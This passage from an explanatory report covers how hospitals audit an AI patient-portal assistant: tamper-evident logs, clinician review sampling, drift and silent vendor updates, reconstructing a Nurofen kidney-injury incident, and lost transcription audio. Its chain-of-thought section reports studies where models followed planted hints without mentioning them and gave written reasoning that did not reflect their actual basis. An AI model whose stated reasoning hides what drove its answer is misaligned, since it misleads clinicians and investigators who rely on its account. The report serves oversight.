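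Nakrani found that recording without protection took 0.00024 milliseconds, so AuditWeave was about 93 times slower. But even at its slowest, AuditWeave would need only about 1.2 seconds of computing to record 30,000 entries a day. These figures come from different computers and artificial workloads, so they do not show which system is fastest.

The greater burden is staff time. Someone has to protect the signing keys, check the log against the witness's anchors, investigate breaks in the chain and keep old versions of the rules. If nobody verifies the log, the chain offers little protection.

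An ordinary database with restricted access is enough when the people who use the log trust those who run it. A hospital counting false alarms during a pilot can let the software add entries, prevent users from editing them, and keep backups under a different administrator. *Audit Trails* accepts entries that are either tamper-evident or read-only. Duke takes a similar approach by copying Scout's prompts and responses into a separate log index, so someone who changed one copy would also have to change the other.

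Cryptographic evidence is worth adding when whoever controls the log could gain by changing it. If the vendor stores the only record of what its search retrieved, the hospital has no other way to confirm that the vendor has not altered it since the patient's injury. A hospital that keeps its own log needs the same evidence to convince a patient's lawyer or a regulator. Cryptographic evidence is also useful for a log shared between institutions, because neither controls the other's administrators.

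A hospital can get much of this protection without building a chain. Each night, it can export the day's log to a file and send a fingerprint of that file to an outside witness. If anyone later changes the file, its fingerprint will no longer match the one the witness holds. The method doesn't show which entry changed, and it leaves each day's entries unprotected until the nightly export. That may be an acceptable compromise for a portal assistant whose errors are usually discovered days or weeks later.

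## Reviewing past outputs and reconstructing an incident

A log helps only if someone reads it. Many harmful replies never lead to a complaint, because the patient recovers, blames something else or goes to another hospital. A hospital therefore needs clinicians to routinely audit a sample of past outputs. It also needs a procedure for reconstructing a single case after an injury.

### Choosing and reading the sample

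The audit team should sample drafts from each verdict separately. Reading only the blocked and escalated drafts would reveal false alarms but no misses, so the sample must include drafts that the filter allowed. The team should treat drafts allowed after a repair as a separate group, because a repair can remove whatever triggered a check and leave the danger in place, as it did with the Nurofen reply.

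The held and allowed groups differ greatly in size, so the team has to weight the results by group size. Suppose the filter holds 585 of 10,000 daily outputs and allows the other 9,415. Reviewers read 100 held drafts and find 15 harmful, then read 300 allowed drafts and find one. Pooling the samples gives 16 in 400, or 4%, which is far too high. Weighting them gives about 88 harmful drafts a day among those held and 31 among those allowed, or 1.2% of all outputs. The estimate of 31 is based on a single harmful draft, and its 95% interval runs from about 1 to about 170.

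As in the test of the filter, two reviewers should judge each draft separately, without seeing the filter's verdict. For an audit they also need the chart as it stood that day, and they should not know what happened to the patient. For a withheld case they need the draft itself, whereas the physician in the Duke study had only the fixed message. A hospital could adapt the procedure in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), in which five physicians rated three models' answers to 30 patient questions, in random order and without the models' names. They scored each answer on criteria that included accuracy, completeness, urgency and potential harm.

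With only one reviewer, the result can depend on that person's standard. In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), two clinicians judged whether changes in medical models' answers were harmful. They rated 17.3% to 33.3% of the changes as harmful, presumably one figure for each clinician, and agreed that a change was harmful in only 13.3% of cases. If that reading is right, they gave the same rating 76% of the time, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only about 0.39 because most of the changes they agreed on were ones they rated harmless. In *Real-world Deployment and Evaluation of PErioperative AI CHatbot (PEACH)* (2024), a study of a chatbot for care around surgery, pairwise agreement among consultants (senior doctors) was 0.610 and 0.784. An audit report should therefore give the reviewers' agreement beside each rate of harm.

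For each confirmed miss, the team updates the hazard log, adds the draft to the test set and corrects the rule. It should also run the corrected rule over stored drafts to find other patients who received similar advice. Regular expert feedback may also improve the assistant. *Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment* (2024) describes CataractBot, a chatbot for eye patients. Experts help check its answers, and the share marked "accurate and complete" rose from 65.60% in its first four weeks to 84.62% in its final four. Without a comparison group, other reasons for the rise, such as easier questions, are hard to exclude.

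### How many outputs to read

The formula for tests without a failure also gives the size of an audit sample. For a random sample of *n* outputs to have a 95% chance of including a harmful one when 1% are harmful:

1 − 0.99^*n* ≥ 0.95, which gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The team therefore has to read 299 outputs, assuming that reviewers recognize every harmful one. If they recognize four in five, the team has to read 373.

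Allowed drafts require a much larger sample because the filter has already removed most of the harmful ones. If one allowed draft in 940 is harmful, as in the staffing example, a sample needs about 2,820 drafts to have a 95% chance of including a harmful one. If two reviewers each spend two minutes on every draft, the review would take 188 hours in total, or about 14 hours a week over three months.

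A targeted search can find some errors sooner. The hospital could list every allowed draft that names a painkiller and went to a patient with an eGFR below 30, then have a pharmacist read them all. The hospital still needs the random sample, because a targeted search finds only hazards that someone has thought of.

### Voluntary feedback in Brussels

Ratings from users cost less than an audit, but users may stop giving them. In *Implementation of Large Language Models in Electronic Health Records*, Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel describe a chatbot at Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels. It runs Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, on the hospital's own server and answers clinicians' questions from within the patient record.

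In a one-month pilot with 28 physicians, users rated 47 of 815 replies, or 5.8%. The hospital then opened the chatbot to all its physicians, nurses and students. From 8 May to 13 October 2025, 1,028 users held 14,910 conversations but left only 190 ratings, covering less than 1% of replies. Of those ratings, 90 were positive and 100 negative. Griot and colleagues suspect that the pilot's volunteers were unusually enthusiastic and gave more feedback because they knew they were part of a study. Busy clinicians also had little reason to rate a reply that was good enough.

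The pilot ratings uncovered faults. Omission was the most common reason for a negative rating, and one comment pointed to pathology reports that the chatbot could not find because the hospital's software had not indexed them correctly. But counting positive and negative ratings alone would have missed some errors. One user rated a reply positively but commented that it had misreported the details of an eye operation.

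A lack of complaints is weak evidence of safety. In the staffing example, 10 harmful outputs are missed each day. If clinicians rated 1% of replies, they would rate one of these about every ten days, and the rating would be negative only if they noticed the error. With the portal assistant, a clinician who noticed an error would probably correct the draft before sending it, so most errors that reach patients are ones nobody would have reported.

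Griot and colleagues suggest sampling conversations at random and detecting unsafe replies automatically. Reviewing a random sample of 299 replies over the same five months would have required about two reviews a day. The 190 ratings represent a similar number of judgments, but users chose which replies to rate, so the ratings cannot give a reliable error rate for the unrated replies.

### Detecting drift

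Drift is a change in a system's behavior after its release. It can follow an update to the model, the prompt or the rules, or a change in the patients who use it.

After a change to the rules, the hospital can run the old and new versions over last month's stored drafts. Because the gates are fixed code, any difference in verdicts comes from the rules, and a clinician can read each affected draft. A new model or prompt produces different drafts, so the hospital has to run both versions on a fixed set of cases, several times each, and compare how often each produces a harmful draft. Changing one component at a time makes the cause of a difference easier to find.

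Chishti and Oyinloye (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, propose grouping such tests by type of risk and rejecting an update that falls below a set standard. In exploratory tests on several model versions, they found declines in particular areas that did not show in overall scores. The Brussels hospital tests a new model on medical exam questions and internal tasks, then gives it to selected physicians for a fixed trial period before releasing it to everyone.

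Between changes, the hospital can watch how often each rule holds a draft. Suppose the kidney rule usually escalates about 40 drafts a week, then escalates only 22. Chance alone would produce a week that low less than 1% of the time. The cause may be harmless, or the model may have started writing "Nurofen" instead of "ibuprofen", which the rule may not recognise. A drop of 18 would go unnoticed in the total of roughly 4,100 flags a week.

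A vendor can also change a hosted model without telling its customers. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored 189 endpoints (the addresses through which programs call hosted models) from 10 providers. Every hour for more than four months, the researchers requested a single token from each endpoint and compared its probabilities with earlier ones. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Of these changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose users might expect more stability. When the researchers asked two of the providers about the changes, both declined to give details, but one said it makes changes regularly.

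Many kinds of change can have this effect. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists fine-tuning, changes to hidden instructions and quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory. It also develops low-cost tests for users who have no access to a model's internals. After a silent change, the model in the hospital's compliance documents may not be the one that users receive, as *Silent Updates* (2026) points out. A hospital that depends on a vendor should run its fixed cases on a schedule, even when nobody has announced an update.

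### Reconstructing the ibuprofen incident

The patient with an eGFR of 28 is now in the hospital with kidney failure, nine weeks after receiving the Nurofen reply. Before analyzing the case, the review team should stop any scheduled deletion, copy the records and check the log against the outside witness's anchor. It can then put the events in order. This timeline adds some invented entries to the record of the reply:

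| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before the reply | Laboratory reports an eGFR of 28 | Laboratory system |
| 10:14:07 | Filter returns the first draft because it contains a dose | Event 7f01 |
| 10:14:15 | Filter allows the second draft | Event 7f02 |
| 10:20:31 | Reply appears on the clinician's screen | Portal |
| 10:20:53 | Clinician sends it unchanged | Portal |
| 10:21:40 | Patient opens it | Portal |
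| Four weeks after the reply | Pharmacist adds Nurofen to the drug-name list, now version 2.0 | Change log |
| Nine weeks after the reply | Patient's admission with kidney failure | Patient's chart |

The team must test the draft with the versions in force on the day of the reply, rule set 3.4 and drug-name list 1.9. With list 2.0, the kidney rule would catch Nurofen, and the team might wrongly conclude that the rule had failed to run.

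The team also has to establish what information the model, the filter and the clinician each had. The model received an orthopedic note and the medication list. The filter received the draft but did not fetch the eGFR, because the rule found no ibuprofen. The clinician had the reply on screen for 22 seconds. The event record contains the text of the reply but not the page layout, so the team needs to open the portal version from that day to check whether it displayed any kidney results.

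The evidence can then support or exclude each possible cause:

| Possible cause | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| No recent kidney result existed | The laboratory had reported one three weeks earlier | Excluded |
| The search missed the result | The stored passages contain no eGFR | Supported |
| The model ignored a result it had received | The stored passages contain no eGFR | Excluded |
| The kidney rule was switched off | The log has its result for both drafts | Excluded |
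| The kidney rule missed the drug | It found no ibuprofen, and list 1.9 lacks Nurofen | Supported |
| The repair left the danger in place | It removed the dose but kept the recommendation | Supported |
| The clinician did not check the kidney results | The audit log shows no visit to that page before sending | Supported for that session |
| Someone changed the record after the injury | The fingerprints match an anchor from the day of the reply | Excluded |
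| Nurofen caused the kidney failure | The failure followed the reply | Undecided |

A test can confirm the finding about the drug-name list. The team runs the old rule set on the second draft with list 1.9, and the kidney rule does not flag it. The team then adds only "Nurofen" to the list and runs the rule again. If the verdict changes to escalate, the missing name was enough to let the draft through.

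The clinician's part is harder to judge because the clinician may have read the kidney results earlier and forgotten them, which only an interview could reveal. The team could also show the same screen, mixed with ordinary drafts, to several other clinicians who do not know about the injury. If most of them would send the reply, retraining the original clinician will not prevent similar incidents.

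The team cannot determine from the log whether Nurofen caused the kidney failure. The reply did not include a dose, so the team has to ask the patient how much they took, for how long, and whether they were already taking it. A kidney specialist would then consider other causes, such as dehydration, an infection or another drug.

If the hospital had checked its stored drafts against list 2.0 on the day the pharmacist updated the list, staff could have found this reply and contacted the patient five weeks before the admission.

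### Why a rerun may give a different answer

Reviewers may want to rerun the model to find out whether it would recommend Nurofen again. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, explain that two runs can diverge at several points, including the text that the model receives, its choice of words and the tools around it. For the portal assistant, the options are as follows:

| Step | Can the hospital repeat it? |
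|---|---|
| Search of the chart | Only by reusing the stored passages, since the chart may have changed |
| Model on the hospital's own server | Often, with the same model files, settings and numerical routines |
| Model on a vendor's server | Not reliably |
| Rule gates | Yes, with the same code, lists and laboratory values |
| Clinician's review | No |

Sampling is one reason a rerun can differ from the original reply. The software usually picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, and a different early choice can change the rest of the reply. If the model recommends Nurofen in 10% of runs, there is about a 12% chance that 20 reruns will all omit it. A few harmless reruns therefore do not show that the original reply was extremely unlikely or that someone invented it.

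To make an output repeatable, the software can save the state of its random number generator, or set the temperature to 0 so that it always picks the most probable token. Even at temperature 0, answers can differ because computers round the numbers they store, so the order of addition affects the result. With three significant digits, for example, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010.

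Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of the variation to how busy the server is. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which numbers are added. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change the next token when the two most likely tokens are almost tied, according to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026). The original draft may have come from a busy server on a weekday morning, while a reviewer reruns the prompt at night with no other requests in the batch.

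*The Unseen Variable* reports that Thinking Machines Lab sent the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature 0 to a version of Qwen3-235B, the model family that the Brussels hospital uses, and received 80 different answers. After the lab rewrote the numerical routines so that batch size no longer affected the output, all 1,000 answers were identical. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports a speed penalty of about 61.5% for an early implementation. It also describes a method that enforces identical output only for selected requests, so a hospital could limit the slowdown to clinical drafts.

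None of this helps if the original model is no longer available. A vendor may have retired it or updated it without notice, and a hospital cannot restore it without the model's files. A hospital that runs an open model can archive the files along with the settings and software versions.

Reruns are still useful for comparing possible causes. The team could run the stored input 100 times unchanged and 100 times with the eGFR added. If the model recommended ibuprofen in 60 runs without the eGFR and 3 with it, the failed search probably made a large difference. But if the vendor has changed the model since the incident, the comparison applies to the new model rather than the one that wrote the reply.

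### Written reasoning as an audit record

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, which is called chain-of-thought. Recent studies suggest that it would be a mistake for a reviewer to take a statement in this text, such as "the patient has no kidney problems", as the reason for the model's recommendation.

Afolabi and colleagues tested three commercial models from 2025, ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 100 medical exam questions. They redacted one reasoning step at a time and ran each model again. Only about 10% of the redactions changed the answer. This result can be interpreted in more than one way, because an exam question often contains several clues to the same answer.

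In a more troubling test, the researchers added a hint to each question that named a wrong option as correct. The models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and Claude mentioned it about half the time. A patient who writes "Nurofen usually works for me" could similarly influence a draft without any sign of it in the written reasoning.

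Xu and colleagues changed clinical details in exam questions, such as a patient's age or the severity of a disease. When they replaced "acute mountain sickness" with "chronic mountain sickness" in one question, Llama 3.1 8B still reasoned about the acute form and gave the same answer. Across eleven open models, the reasoning did not reflect the change and the answer stayed the same in 72.9% of cases. The rate ranged from 26% for Meditron 7B to 96% for BioMistral 7B.

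The two clinicians found that the original answer remained defensible for 98.5% of the edited questions they reviewed, so an unchanged answer was usually reasonable. Some of the edits may also have been too minor to mention, so 72.9% probably overstates how often the reasoning was misleading. But corrupting the written reasoning left accuracy about the same, which suggests that the models often did not depend on it. Most of the models were small, and the reasoning text of the three commercial models was unavailable.

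In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that written reasoning does not suffice as an explanation without further checks. They acknowledge other researchers' warning that tests with hints can overstate the problem, but consider any notable degree of it dangerous in high-stakes uses. They used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers involving chain-of-thought. In 14 of the 35 medical papers, a central claim depended on the written reasoning reflecting how the model reached its answer.

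*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) notes that a model's reasoning can be complete and correct without having caused its answer. An explanation that clinicians grade highly may therefore still mislead an investigator about why the model gave that answer.

A hospital should store the reasoning as something the model wrote, and check it against the rest of the record. If the reasoning for the Nurofen draft includes "recent blood tests are normal" but the stored passages contain no blood tests, the reviewer can establish that the model invented the statement. To find out whether the statement affected the recommendation, the reviewer has to change the input and compare many runs. Barez and colleagues still see value in written reasoning for communication and monitoring. An alarming sentence is a good reason to look more closely, but reviewers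 should not close an investigation because of a reassuring one.

### Deleted audio

The most important evidence is often the source material, but a tool may not keep it. *OpenAI’s transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say* (Burke and Schellmann, 2024) describes software from Nabla that used a version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, to turn conversations between doctors and patients into notes. Nabla estimated that the tool had transcribed 7 million visits. The tool erased the original audio, which the company's technology chief attributed to "data safety reasons".

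Whisper sometimes transcribes sentences that nobody spoke. Koenecke (2024) ran 13,140 audio segments through it and found that nearly 40% of these hallucinations were harmful or concerning. The figure does not give an error rate for Nabla's notes, because it is a share of hallucinations rather than transcripts, and Nabla had adapted its version of Whisper to medical language. Nobody can calculate that rate from past visits without the audio. William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, told Burke and Schellmann that errors can't be caught once the ground truth is removed.

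Nabla required clinicians to edit and approve each note, but this review relied on their memory of the conversation. If a clinician didn't notice that a note included a drug nobody had mentioned, they could not check it against the recording a month later.

A reviewer with the saved audio could listen to it and compare it with the stored note without running the model. Rerunning the model would not reliably reproduce the original transcript. Futurism quotes a post by Koenecke saying that Whisper produced different hallucinations when run again on the same file.

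These reports describe Nabla's practice in 2024, so a hospital considering the tool should ask what the company keeps now. Since then, MedLog has given hospitals a format that can link a note to its recording, but using it is voluntary. The EU's requirement to keep logs, which has been postponed, does not specify whether they must include audio.

As with text traces, the main reason to delete recordings is privacy, since patients may mention relatives, crimes or abuse. Storage is cheap, because a 20-minute visit recorded at 32 kilobits per second takes only about 5 megabytes. A hospital could keep each recording until the clinician has approved the note and the patient has had time to dispute it. With patients' consent, it could keep a small random sample for longer so auditors can measure how often the notes differ from what people said.
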